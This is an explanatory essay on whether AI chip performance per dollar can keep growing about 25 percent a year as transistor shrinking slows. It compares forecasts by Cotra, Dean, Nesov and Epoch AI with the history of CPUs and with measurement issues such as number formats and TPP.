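# Whether chip performance can keep improving at about 25 percent a year after Moore's law slows

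## What the 25 percent claim says and how chip progress is measured

Computer chips have provided more and more computation per dollar for over sixty years. AI forecasts depend on that trend, because the computation a company can put into AI is roughly the money it spends multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. Forecasters usually assume that computation per dollar will keep growing by roughly 20 to 40 percent a year. That assumption is less safe than it was, because much of the past improvement came from shrinking the parts of a chip, and manufacturers now shrink them more slowly.

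The claim is that chip performance can keep improving by about 25 percent a year after Moore's law slows. The 25 percent is a round figure within the range that forecasters use. For example, Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years for 50 years, which means 32 percent more computation per dollar each year. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* objected that this was too optimistic.

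### Transistors, Moore's law and Dennard scaling

A chip is a piece of silicon that carries a very large number of transistors. A transistor is an electronic switch in which the voltage on one terminal, the gate, determines whether current can flow between two others. Engineers wire these switches into circuits that add, multiply and store numbers. An accelerator, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, has many arithmetic circuits working in parallel. This suits AI because most of the computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. The usual measure of an accelerator's speed is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second.

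Manufacturers improve transistors in generations called process nodes. The Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90 percent of the world's advanced chips in 2024, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2025). It gives its nodes names such as N5, N3 and N2. The numbers once referred to a length in nanometres but no longer do. Transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, is a better guide to how much has changed between nodes.

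Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The original version, in Moore's *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), was based on cost. Putting more components on one piece of silicon makes each of them cheaper, until defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per circuit, and that number had been doubling every year. Moore extended the trend ten years and predicted 65,000 components by 1975. The forecast was based on five data points, for 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's online history *1965*.

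Ten years later, Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth in chip complexity since 1959 into three factors that multiplied together. By the annual doubling rule, complexity had grown about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer circuits and devices that left less of the silicon unused. Moore thought the unused space had nearly run out, with a factor of four at most still to gain, so he lowered the forecast to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade, with larger chips and finer lines still adding to growth.

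Doubling the number of transistors per chip every two years means growth of 41 percent a year. Transistors per dollar grow at the same rate only if the cost of a chip stays the same, as it roughly did for decades. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review says this ended around 2012, when the cost per transistor began to level off. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* dates the change to 2011 and says the cost has risen since. Both rely on industry estimates, because foundries do not publish their costs. If the estimates are right, transistor counts have kept pace with Moore's law for more than a decade without a matching fall in the cost per transistor.

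For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out why in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. Dividing a transistor's lengths and voltages by a factor κ, and multiplying the concentration of the impurities that make silicon conduct by κ, leaves the electric fields inside unchanged, so the small device behaves like the large one. Current and switching delay both fall by a factor of κ. Power is voltage times current, so power per circuit falls by a factor of κ². Area falls by the same factor, so power per square millimetre stays the same. With κ at 1.4, about one generation, a square millimetre holds twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, and produces the same heat, so it does about 2.7 times the work per joule.

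*Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) explains that without Dennard scaling, adding transistors would eventually melt the chip, because no cooling could carry the heat away fast enough.

Dennard and colleagues tested the rule on devices shrunk by a factor of five, and the measured curves, once rescaled, matched those of the larger devices. The exception they reported was the small current that leaks through a transistor when it is off. This leakage depends exponentially on voltage, at a rate set by temperature and not by size, so lowering the voltage increased it. In 1974 this mattered mainly for memory chips. By the mid-2000s, with supply voltages near one volt and gate insulators a few atoms thick, designers could not keep lowering the voltage, and Dennard scaling failed.

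Switching power is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times clock frequency. At a fixed voltage, shrinking transistors by a factor of κ cuts the energy of each switching event only by κ but fits κ² as many transistors into the same area, so heat per square millimetre rises by a factor of κ at the same clock speed. Clock speeds have been flat since 2004, as Constantin notes. Designers turned to doing more operations in parallel, which AI accelerators take to an extreme.

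### Four measures of the same chip

A quoted rate of chip progress may refer to any of four measures. Performance per chip is the peak FLOP/s of the whole product, which may now contain several dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package. Performance density is peak FLOP/s per square millimetre of silicon. Energy efficiency is FLOP/s per watt, which is the same as operations per joule. Price-performance is FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price, adjusted for inflation. A hypothetical pair of chips launched two years apart shows how far these measures can diverge (a teraFLOP/s is a trillion operations a second).

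| | Older chip | Newer chip | Ratio | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 16-bit | 1,000 teraFLOP/s | 3,000 teraFLOP/s | 3.0 | 73% |
| Silicon area | 800 mm² | 1,600 mm² | 2.0 | 41% |
| Power | 800 W | 1,200 W | 1.5 | 22% |
| Price | $20,000 | $50,000 | 2.5 | 58% |
| Speed per mm² | 1.25 teraFLOP/s | 1.88 teraFLOP/s | 1.5 | 22% |
| Speed per watt | 1.25 teraFLOP/s | 2.50 teraFLOP/s | 2.0 | 41% |
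| Speed per dollar | 0.05 teraFLOP/s | 0.06 teraFLOP/s | 1.2 | 10% |

The seller can truthfully advertise a tripling in performance, but a buyer with a fixed budget gets 20 percent more after two years. Either side of the argument over the 25 percent claim could cite this pair of chips.

The gains in real chips also depend on the measure used. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts Nvidia's GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 but about 37 times the performance per dollar, since it costs 5.5 times as much. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to be six times as fast as the H100, the standard AI chip of 2024. Rubin would also have 2.4 times the silicon area, so performance per square millimetre would be 2.5 times as high after three years, a gain of about 35 percent a year.

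Dean presents that 35 percent as a continuation of Epoch AI's historical trend, but the two rates measure different things. The matching trend in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), a doubling every 2.3 years, is for speed per chip and does not correct for chips getting bigger.

The number format, meaning how many bits represent each number, can distort all four measures. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers need less silicon, so a chip does more operations per second in a shorter format. Epoch AI found that the H100's peak speed is about 15 times higher with 16-bit numbers (FP16) than with ordinary 32-bit ones (FP32), and about 30 times higher with 8-bit integers. Comparing last year's chip at 16 bits with this year's at 8 bits would therefore show a doubling even if the two chips were identical.

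Total Processing Performance, or TPP, is a partial remedy. It is peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit width. US export controls rely on it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the exact terms. A multiplication with its addition counts as two operations, and the peak is the highest the manufacturer advertises, excluding the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros. For example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. The same rule defines performance density as TPP divided by the area of the logic dies. By Dean's figures, the H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a performance density of 19.4. An H100-equivalent is 15,800 TPP of capacity on any chips. The bureau's *Revision to License Review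 Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) still uses TPP, setting a ceiling of 21,000 in deciding which chips may qualify for case-by-case review for export to China.

TPP still depends partly on number format, though. In Epoch AI's H100 figures, going from 16 to 8 bits leaves TPP unchanged because speed doubles as the number of bits halves. Going from ordinary FP32 to FP16 raises TPP about 7.5 times, because Nvidia built the chip's fastest matrix units for the shorter formats. A TPP series that spans the years when designers added those units therefore combines a one-time gain from the redesign with any underlying trend. A growth rate measured at one fixed format is cleaner, where the data allow it.

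All of these are also peak figures from specification sheets. Epoch AI estimates that chips reach between 20 and 70 percent of peak performance in AI training, partly because memory cannot always deliver data fast enough.

### Where performance per dollar comes from

Price-performance splits into three factors, much as Moore split complexity in 1975:

FLOP/s per dollar = transistors per mm² × FLOP/s per transistor × mm² per dollar

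The units cancel, so this is true by definition. If the older invented chip has 80 billion transistors and the newer one has 200 billion, density rises from 100 to 125 million transistors per mm², a factor of 1.25. Performance per transistor rises from 12,500 to 15,000 FLOP/s, a factor of 1.2. The chip area a dollar buys falls from 0.04 to 0.032 mm², a factor of 0.8. The product of these three factors is 1.2, as in the last row of the table.

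Shrinking transistors affects the first factor. Design affects the second, through specialised matrix units, shorter number formats and a larger share of the silicon devoted to arithmetic. Price affects the third, and it includes everything the buyer pays for, such as the processed silicon, defective chips, memory, packaging and the seller's profit margin.

The factors affect one another. A newer node usually costs more per square millimetre, so a gain in the first factor usually brings a loss in the third. Power is not a separate factor, but it has limited the second since Dennard scaling ended, because a dense chip that cannot shed its heat has to run slower or leave some of its transistors idle.

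Multiplying the first and third factors gives transistors per dollar, which is close to what Moore was tracking in 1965. If transistors per dollar have stopped growing, as the cost estimates from 2011 and 2012 suggest, all further growth in price-performance has to come from FLOP/s per transistor. If density instead grows 12 percent a year and the price of silicon stays the same, better design has to raise FLOP/s per transistor by about 12 percent a year for price-performance to grow 25 percent. If a dollar also buys 5 percent less silicon each year, the required increase is more than 17 percent.

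### What 25 percent a year amounts to

Small differences in the annual growth rate compound into large differences in performance over a decade. At an annual rate g, performance doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is 3.1 years at 25 percent.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 years | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 25% | 3.1 years | 3.1 times | 9.3 times |
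| 35% | 2.3 years | 4.5 times | 20 times |
| 41% (doubling every two years) | 2.0 years | 5.7 times | 32 times |
| 49% | 1.7 years | 7.3 times | 54 times |

The bottom row shows the growth in performance per dollar that Epoch AI measured for AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, which it still listed as the current figure in November 2026. Growth of 25 percent a year would be a marked slowdown from that rate, but still far from stagnation. A developer who plans on 25 percent a year and gets 10 percent would have to spend 3.6 times as much as budgeted in the tenth year to buy the planned amount of computation.

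The right measure for the 25 percent depends on what the forecaster multiplies it by. A forecast that starts from budgets needs price-performance. Dean starts from the area of silicon that factories can produce and therefore needs performance density. Performance per chip is right only for a forecast that starts from the number of chips, and it overstates progress whenever chips are getting larger.

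The claim also needs a starting date, because Moore's law has slowed in several senses at different times. Power stopped scaling in the mid-2000s, and cost per transistor levelled off around 2012. Transistors are still getting smaller, but the industry's 2022 roadmap, quoted in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, projected that this would "slow down and saturate around 2028". Growth since 2012 is therefore evidence of how chips can improve after transistors stop getting cheaper, but not after they stop shrinking.

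The claim is that peak performance per inflation-adjusted dollar, at a fixed number format, will grow by at least 25 percent a year on average over the ten years from 2026. The average matters because progress comes in jumps, when buyers move to a new generation of chips, so neither two or three flat years nor a single doubling would settle whether the claim is true.

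## The case that gains continue at 25 percent a year or more

Most forecasters who expect fast gains to last accept that transistors will shrink more slowly. They argue that other sources of progress still have room to grow, and that the overall trend has already continued after several of its causes ended. The rates they predict differ because they disagree and also measure different things.

### Cotra's forecast of computing prices

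Cotra's 2020 draft report was an early forecast of this kind. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, using biological reference points such as the computation a human brain performs. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much, based on the price of computation, how much the developer would spend on one training run, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed.

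Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve 20 times over 50 years, making computation about a million times cheaper. She assumed the price would level off after roughly that improvement. At 25 percent a year, the same improvement would take 62 years, and at 10 percent it would take 145.

The median date in Cotra's report was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025). Two later models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, kept Cotra's method for estimating how much computation is needed. They also assume that AI systems take over part of hardware and software research, so better AI speeds up further progress in both.

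### Dean's derivation of 35 percent

Dean wrote his forecast for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. He forecast that each year a given area of silicon would deliver 1.35 times as much performance and factories would produce 1.65 times as much AI chip area. Multiplied together, these rates would increase the world's stock of AI computation by a factor of about 2.25 a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

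The 1.35 is based on Dean's comparison of the H100 with Rubin, which he knew only from rumours and expected to be the standard chip three years later. His figures for these two chips and the B200, which came between them, show where the gain comes from (a petaFLOP/s is a thousand teraFLOP/s).

| | H100 | B200 | Rubin (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, FP16 | 1 petaFLOP/s | 2.5 petaFLOP/s | 6 petaFLOP/s |
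| Silicon area (H100 = 1) | 1 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Speed per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 1 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

The gains in the table's two steps have different causes. Nvidia made the H100 and the B200 on versions of the same TSMC process, N5, so smaller transistors contributed little to the 25 percent gain per unit of area between them. For the step from the B200 to Rubin, Dean lists a factor of 1.2 from more silicon, 1.7 from the move to TSMC's N3 process and 1.1 from miscellaneous improvements. He gives the total as 2.4, but these factors multiply to 2.24. The slip is minor, because with 2.24 the gain per unit of area over the three years is still 2.3-fold, or 33 percent a year.

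The factor of 1.7 matters much more. Without it, performance per unit of area would have grown only 11 to 14 percent a year, depending on the total used. Dean's 35 percent therefore depends on about one full process generation every three years, with a large gain each time.

Dean also assumes that Nvidia's best chip is a fair guide to the average chip. He estimates that Nvidia supplied about 60 percent of the market, and its competitors depend on the same improvements at TSMC. He projects that the average AI chip will go from 0.66 times the H100's performance density in 2023 to 2.4 times in 2027. The trend alone would give 2.2 times in 2027, but he adds a little for AI-assisted design and for chips specialised in running models.

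He also projects that the total cost of owning one H100-equivalent will fall from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027, which means 35 percent more performance per dollar each year. The power needed to run it in a data centre falls from 1.3 kilowatts to 0.55 over the same period, so performance per watt improves by 24 percent a year, slightly below 25 percent even in this optimistic forecast.

### How much design must add if density slows

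In a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, where he posts as romeo, Dean explained where he thought the 35 percent had come from. With the number format held constant, he attributed about 25 percent a year to transistor density and about 10 percent to Nvidia's chip design. These compound to 37.5 percent, which is close to 35 percent given that the figures are rough.

By this split, density accounts for about 70 percent of the past growth on a logarithmic scale. Continued gains are therefore harder to argue for, because density growth is now slowing. The next table shows how much design and packaging would have to add each year to keep performance per unit of area growing at 25 or 35 percent.

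| Growth in transistor density | Needed from design and packaging for 25% | Needed for 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 8% |
| 20% | 4% | 13% |
| 15% | 9% | 17% |
| 10% | 14% | 23% |
| 5% | 19% | 29% |

If density growth slows to 10 percent a year, design and packaging have to supply about 14 percent a year to keep total gains at 25 percent, because 1.25 divided by 1.10 is 1.136. That is somewhat more than the 10 percent a year Dean credits to design in the past. Over ten years, it compounds to a 3.6-fold gain instead of a 2.6-fold one. Keeping total gains at 35 percent a year would be much harder, since design would have to improve at more than twice its past rate.

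Dean thinks density growth has slowed by a factor of two at most, and he expects it to average 10 to 20 percent a year through 2045. He bases this on TSMC's coming nodes and on new machines from ASML, the Dutch company whose equipment prints the finest patterns on chips. These High-NA machines, and the planned Hyper-NA ones, collect light over a wider angle and can therefore print finer lines. Dean also thinks new kinds of computing or manufacturing could bring sudden gains.

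He expects performance per unit of area to grow 25 percent a year through 2045, unless someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks) before then. If density grows 15 percent a year, the middle of his range, better design has to add only 9 percent, slightly less than it has in the past. If density grows only 10 percent, the bottom of his range, design has to add 14 percent. His forecast therefore requires density to keep growing by at least 10 percent a year for two decades, or design to improve faster than it has, but it doesn't require a breakthrough in chip design.

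### Nesov's slowdown and the replies to it

Dean gave this split in a discussion that began with a more pessimistic post, Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). Nesov argued that the computation used to train the largest AI models would soon grow much more slowly, mainly because companies could not keep raising their spending. He assumed that chips would keep improving at about the usual rate.

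He started with the computers developers use to train AI models. GPT-4, trained in 2022, used about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, with a combined peak of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in a 16-bit format. By 2024 the largest systems had about 100,000 H100s and reached 10²⁰. A site in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips would reach about 1.1 × 10²¹ in 2026. That would be roughly a 160-fold increase in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

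Spending accounts for most of this. Nesov put the full cost of a 2024 system at $4 to $5 billion and that of the Abilene system at $22 to $28 billion, so spending grew about 2.35 times a year. A complete H100 system cost about $45,000 per chip and a Blackwell system about $55,000, but each Blackwell chip was 2.5 times as fast. Performance per dollar therefore doubled in two years, or 42 percent a year, close to the inflation-adjusted trend of 39 percent that he took from Epoch AI.

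That check covers only one change of chip generation. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, so the measured rate depends a lot on the dates chosen. Nesov's figure also includes the cost of servers, networking and buildings as well as chips.

If the trend continued, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become far more useful by then. If spending stops at $140 billion, training systems can improve only as fast as performance per dollar does, and their yearly growth falls from a factor of 3.55 to about 1.4.

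From 2022 to 2028, training systems would have become about 2,000 times as powerful. Repeating that gain at an annual growth factor of g would take ln 2,000 / ln g years.

| Annual growth | Years to grow 2,000-fold | Year reached, starting in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times | 17 | 2045 |
| 1.40 times | 23 | 2051 |
| 1.25 times | 34 | 2062 |
| 1.10 times | 80 | 2108 |

Nesov worked out only the 1.40 case and rounded the result to 2050. The other rows show how much his conclusion depends on how fast chips improve. The second 2,000-fold increase arrives about a decade later than he forecast if they improve by 25 percent a year, and in the next century if they improve by 10 percent.

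Dean replied that Nesov had overstated the slowdown. He preferred to count silicon instead of dollars, because prices depend partly on chip companies' profit margins. In his version, training computation grows with three factors: performance per unit of area, the total area of AI chips that factories produce, and the share of those chips that goes into one training run. For the next three years he put these at 1.35, 1.65 and 1.5, which multiply to about 3.3, close to Nesov's 3.55.

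After that, the share going to one training run has to stop growing. Production growth also slows once AI chips have used up the spare capacity in TSMC's most advanced factories and further growth depends on new ones. Dean guessed that production would then grow by a factor of 1.3 a year and performance per unit of area by 1.2, for a combined factor of 1.56.

Nesov answered that falling profit margins could not explain the gap between 1.4 and 1.56. He estimated that removing all avoidable margin would save less than three of the 22 years. But he accepted that spending might keep rising slowly. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19 to $26 billion in today's money, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could invest about $80 billion a year. A similar rise after 2028 would allow a training system costing about $840 billion in 2050 and bring the second 2,000-fold increase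 forward to 2045. Spending would grow 1.1 times a year and performance per dollar 1.4 times, for a combined factor of about 1.55. Dean said this sounded reasonable.

Dean and Nesov agreed on the total but not on how fast hardware improves. Dean's 1.2 is the annual multiplier for performance per unit of area, and Nesov's 1.4 is the annual multiplier for performance per dollar. For both to be right, each dollar would have to buy about 17 percent more silicon every year, or the rest of the data centre would have to become much cheaper. Nesov doubted that silicon would get cheaper, because wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) are getting more complicated to make.

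He thought advanced packaging might lower costs in the rest of the data centre. When each package holds more dies, a data centre needs fewer packages for the same computation, which reduces some of the costs that rise with the number of packages. This would improve the price-performance of the whole system even if performance per unit of area stayed the same. But he expected much of this benefit to come before 2030, which makes it less useful for a forecast to 2050.

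In a later comment, Dean raised his estimate for performance per unit of area from 1.2 to 1.25 times a year and added a factor of about 1.1 a year for getting more silicon per dollar. The second factor assumes that manufacturing gets about 5 percent cheaper each year and that a shrinking Nvidia profit margin gives a one-time fourfold gain. Multiplied together, the two factors come to about 1.4 times a year, which is Nesov's rate.

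Without the gain from margins, Dean's forecast would be about 31 percent a year. If the price of silicon also stayed the same, the forecast would be exactly 25 percent. So on his estimates the 25 percent claim holds even without falling prices, but only just. If a square millimetre of silicon became more expensive each year, other gains would have to offset the increase to keep the total at 25 percent.

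Neither of them claimed much certainty. Nesov called the trend an "anchor", meaning a starting point to adjust from, and said that a stall in price-performance would make the slowdown he described worse. Another participant in the discussion objected that chip progress depends on growing research budgets, so flat spending on AI chips could eventually stop it. Nesov answered that the industry had not yet seen the full benefit of the research that this decade's boom was paying for.

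### Forecasts made in 2026

Newer forecasts mostly concern total AI computation, and several measure it in gigawatts of electrical power. Juijn, van Baarsen, Dada and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Forecast — Europe 2031*, expect the world's AI data centres to grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. They expect annual growth to slow from 2.2 times to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because the industry cannot get enough of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. They say they follow a forecast that the AI Futures Project was then preparing, which was more cautious than Dean's.

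Their 1.25 is the growth in power capacity and is unrelated to the claim that chips improve by 25 percent a year. They give no rate for improvements in chips. Power capacity alone doesn't measure computing capacity, because a gigawatt of new chips does more work than a gigawatt of old ones. They note that China has about 11.5 percent of the world's AI capacity in gigawatts but only around 5 percent in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less computation per watt.

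Growth in computation is growth in power multiplied by growth in performance per watt. If performance per watt kept growing at the 24 percent a year in Dean's projections, power growth of 1.25 times a year would make computation grow 1.55 times a year. Dean and Nesov had settled on the same figure by a different method. If performance per watt grew only 10 percent a year, computation would grow less than 1.4 times a year.

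Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* makes the same conversion for OpenAI and Anthropic. It cites forecasts that each company's power capacity will grow to 2.5 to 3 times its size in 2026, and expects computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, to grow to about 4 times its size. Dividing the growth in computing capacity by the growth in power implies that performance per watt rises 33 to 60 percent. This range is wide, comes from rounded numbers, and covers one year in which the two companies were installing new chips very quickly. Still, it suggests that the gains had not slowed to 25 percent by then.

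The slowdown in the growth of total computation was still mostly a forecast in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. In February, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* forecast slower growth in training computation. A slowdown would not contradict what Dean says about chips, because growth in total computation can fall sharply while chips keep improving at the same rate.

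### The argument from earlier replacements

No one in these exchanges can say which technology will drive progress in the 2040s, but Nesov does not consider this strong evidence against continued gains. He argues that people always found it hard to predict what would keep Moore's law going, and it kept going anyway. He is also wary of setting aside "one-time" gains, such as lower profit margins or better chip packaging, because he suspects that the long-run trend consists largely of such gains.

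History gives this case some support. Larger chips and finer lines sustained progress after 1975, as did parallel computation after the mid-2000s, and specialised matrix units and shorter number formats since transistors stopped getting cheaper. Each time, an observer who looked only at the method that was running out would have wrongly predicted the end of fast progress.

If experts usually fail to name the next method even when progress continues, their failure to name one now is only weak evidence that progress will stop. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that progress is as likely to continue as to stop, and that experts fail to name the next method in advance 70 percent of the time when progress continues and always when it stops. Learning that they cannot name a successor then lowers the probability of continued progress from 50 percent to 41 percent.

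That last condition is doubtful. Moore named both of the methods that would continue after 1975, and parallel computers existed long before clock speeds stopped rising. If experts can usually see the next method coming, the lack of a visible one today is more worrying. There have also been only a few such changes, and progress can be much slower after a new method takes over. The argument therefore supports continued improvement in chips better than it supports a rate of 25 percent a year.

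Chip designers have more directions to explore than they used to. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* describes simultaneous innovation in memory, in ways of programming chips and in the basic form of the computation. It argues that peak FLOP/s and similar measures tracked real progress well only while designs stayed fairly similar. If that is right, AI developers could get more out of each dollar from a successor to Moore's law that doesn't show up in FLOP/s per dollar, even if the 25 percent claim fails as measured by peak performance.

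## The case that gains fall well below 25 percent a year

General-purpose processors (CPUs), which run ordinary programs such as browsers and databases, have already gone through the slowdown that sceptics expect for AI chips. Their speed grew by at least 25 percent a year for about fifty years, but has grown more slowly than that since 2003.

### General-purpose processors after 2003

John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* tracks how fast CPUs run a standard set of programs. The figures below come from its opening chapter, "Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis," in the 2019 and 2026 editions.

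| Years | Growth in speed per year | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 to 1986 | 22 to 25% | Better manufacturing |
| 1986 to 2003 | 52% | Better design on top of better manufacturing |
| 2003 to 2011 | 23% | End of Dennard scaling; few more instructions could run at once |
| 2011 to 2015 | Under 12% | Limits to splitting programs among cores |
| After 2015 | 3.5% (2019 edition) or 9% (2026 edition) | Slowing of Moore's law |

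Between 1986 and 2003, CPUs got 52 percent faster each year. Better manufacturing and circuits alone would have made them about 35 percent faster each year, so design added about 13 percent a year (1.52 / 1.35 = 1.126). Over 17 years, this made CPUs 7.5 times as fast as they would otherwise have been.

Much of the design gain came from running several instructions of one program at the same time. To do this, a CPU has to predict which way the program will go at each branch, and it throws away the work when a prediction is wrong. A CPU that predicts correctly 99 percent of the time gets 15 predictions in a row right only 86 percent of the time. Predicting further ahead therefore wastes more and more energy, which designers could no longer accept once Dennard scaling had ended.

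Chipmakers put several processors, called cores, on each chip. Amdahl's law limits how much this helps. If a fraction s of a program has to run in sequence, N cores make it faster by a factor of 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N). When a tenth of the program has to run in sequence, the speedup is 4.7 times with 8 cores and 6.4 times with 16, and it can't exceed 10 times however many cores are added.

Branches and Amdahl's law matter much less for accelerators, because multiplying large tables of numbers involves few branches and splits easily into independent pieces. The 2026 edition presents specialised chips as the only remaining way to make large improvements. The CPU record is therefore weak evidence that accelerators will slow to 9 percent a year. That record also tracks speed on real programs rather than peak FLOP/s, which extra cores can raise a lot without making a typical program run much faster.

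The power limit applies to accelerators, but their makers have partly got around it by selling chips that use more power and cost more. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Nvidia's B300 uses 2.2 to 3.1 times as much power as the top CPUs of 2025 and costs almost five times as much.

The CPU record also shows how long design can make up for slower transistors. Design added about 13 percent a year to CPU performance for 17 years, which is a precedent for the 9 to 14 percent a year that Dean's forecast needs until 2045. After those 17 years, however, total CPU performance growth fell by more than half.

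The last row of the table needs some caution because the 2019 edition had only about three years of data after 2015. Its figure of 3.5 percent a year implied that speed would double every 20 years. The 2026 edition, which includes several more years of chips, gives a doubling time of eight years.

### Epoch AI's model of a plateau

Epoch AI modelled a complete stop in *Predicting GPU Performance*, which it published in 2022. The researchers started with 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and looked for the features that best predicted peak speed in FP32. From 21 candidates they kept two, the number of cores and the process size, meaning the number of nanometres in the name of the process node. A GPU core is a small arithmetic unit, and a large GPU has thousands of them. The fitted equation explains 95 percent of the variation in the logarithm of speed:

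log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size)

The number of cores grew about 29 percent a year and process size fell about 14 percent a year. Together these imply speed grew 34 percent a year. The fastest GPUs improved a little more slowly, at 29 percent a year, doubling every 2.69 years.

Most of the growth in this equation comes from adding cores, but that still depends on shrinking transistors. Without smaller transistors, a chip of a given size can hold more cores only if each core uses fewer of them. The model therefore limits both how small a transistor can get and how few transistors a core can have. Epoch AI chose a range for the smallest transistor mostly between 0.7 and 3 nanometres, with a median of 1.5. The lower end is the width of the current-carrying fin in a transistor that researchers made in 2020. Epoch AI based the smallest core on past designs,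 which had at least 600,000 transistors per core, or about 2.4 million in GPUs used for machine learning.

The researchers then ran the model 1,000 times with different limits and growth rates. In each run, speed follows the old trend until transistors stop shrinking, keeps rising for a while as designers simplify the cores, and then levels off. The median date is 2030 for the end of shrinking and 2033 for the leveling off. Most runs level off between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 teraFLOP/s.

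The next table converts those dates into average growth over the ten years from 2026. It assumes that the fastest GPUs keep improving at 29 percent a year until growth stops, which slightly overstates the averages because growth in the model slows before stopping.

| Growth stops in | Total gain, 2026 to 2036 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.3 times | 3% |
| 2030 | 2.8 times | 11% |
| 2033 | 6.1 times | 20% |
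| 2035 | 10.2 times | 26% |

If the price of a GPU stays the same, the 25 percent claim fails for every plateau date except the last. But growth before the plateau matters as much as the plateau's date. Constantin describes a pessimistic scenario in which peak speed rises a hundredfold between 2022 and 2030 and then stays flat until 2040. If speed rose at a constant rate until 2030, it would still grow tenfold after 2026, so even this scenario averages 26 percent a year over the decade from 2026.

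Current chips have reached the bottom of Epoch AI's range. The H100 does about 67 teraFLOP/s in ordinary FP32, and AMD lists about 163 for its MI300X, released in 2023. If the best FP32 speed grew 25 percent a year from the MI300X's level, it would reach the top of the range in about 2031. FP32 speeds so far are therefore consistent with the model, but they would be much the same if no plateau were coming.

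A bigger problem is that the model measures transistor size by the names of manufacturing processes. TSMC is already making chips on its N2 process in volume, and the 2 is close to the model's median limit of 1.5, but Constantin notes that features on ordinary chips can still be tens of nanometres wide. Epoch AI used the names because they had closely tracked the smallest dimension of real transistors, though it had few data points for the newer designs. The limit may therefore be further away than it appears from the names.

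The ceiling also depends partly on which trend the researchers extrapolated. When they ran the model for the median GPU instead of the fastest ones, performance levelled off higher, at 300 to 5,000 teraFLOP/s, and later, between 2032 and 2044, although a physical limit should be the same for both. Epoch AI trusts the lower figures more, because it thinks the median GPU was improving quickly only by catching up with the fastest ones.

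The model also assumes that transistors shrink at the old rate until they suddenly stop, but the shrinking may instead slow gradually. *The pace of progress 4 years later*, a review of its author's own optimistic 2021 forecast, notes that the industry's roadmap has delayed one planned shrink from 2028 to 2033. Delays like this postpone the plateau but reduce growth in the meantime, so the 25 percent claim could fail even if there is no plateau before 2036.

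### What the model leaves out

Epoch AI's model covers ordinary FP32 arithmetic on GPUs of roughly constant size. It leaves out matrix units, shorter number formats and stacked chips, and it has no separate term for larger chips. AI developers mostly use the matrix units, and the H100's matrix units had already reached the top of the predicted range in 2022, with 1,000 teraFLOP/s in FP16. The B200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100.

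Epoch AI considered larger chips and argued that they would not raise the ceiling much. It cited Pollack's rule, under which performance grows only with the square root of area, so a chip ten times as large would be about 3.2 times as fast. But that rule describes making a single core more complex. Adding more cores of the same kind should raise peak speed in proportion to area, as Epoch AI accepts in a footnote to the same article. The B200 has twice the H100's silicon and is 2.5 times as fast, but under the square-root rule it would be only 1.4 times as fast.

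Epoch AI's other reply, that larger GPUs don't improve price-performance, is stronger. Packages with several dies exceed the model's limit on speed per chip but do little to support the 25 percent claim.

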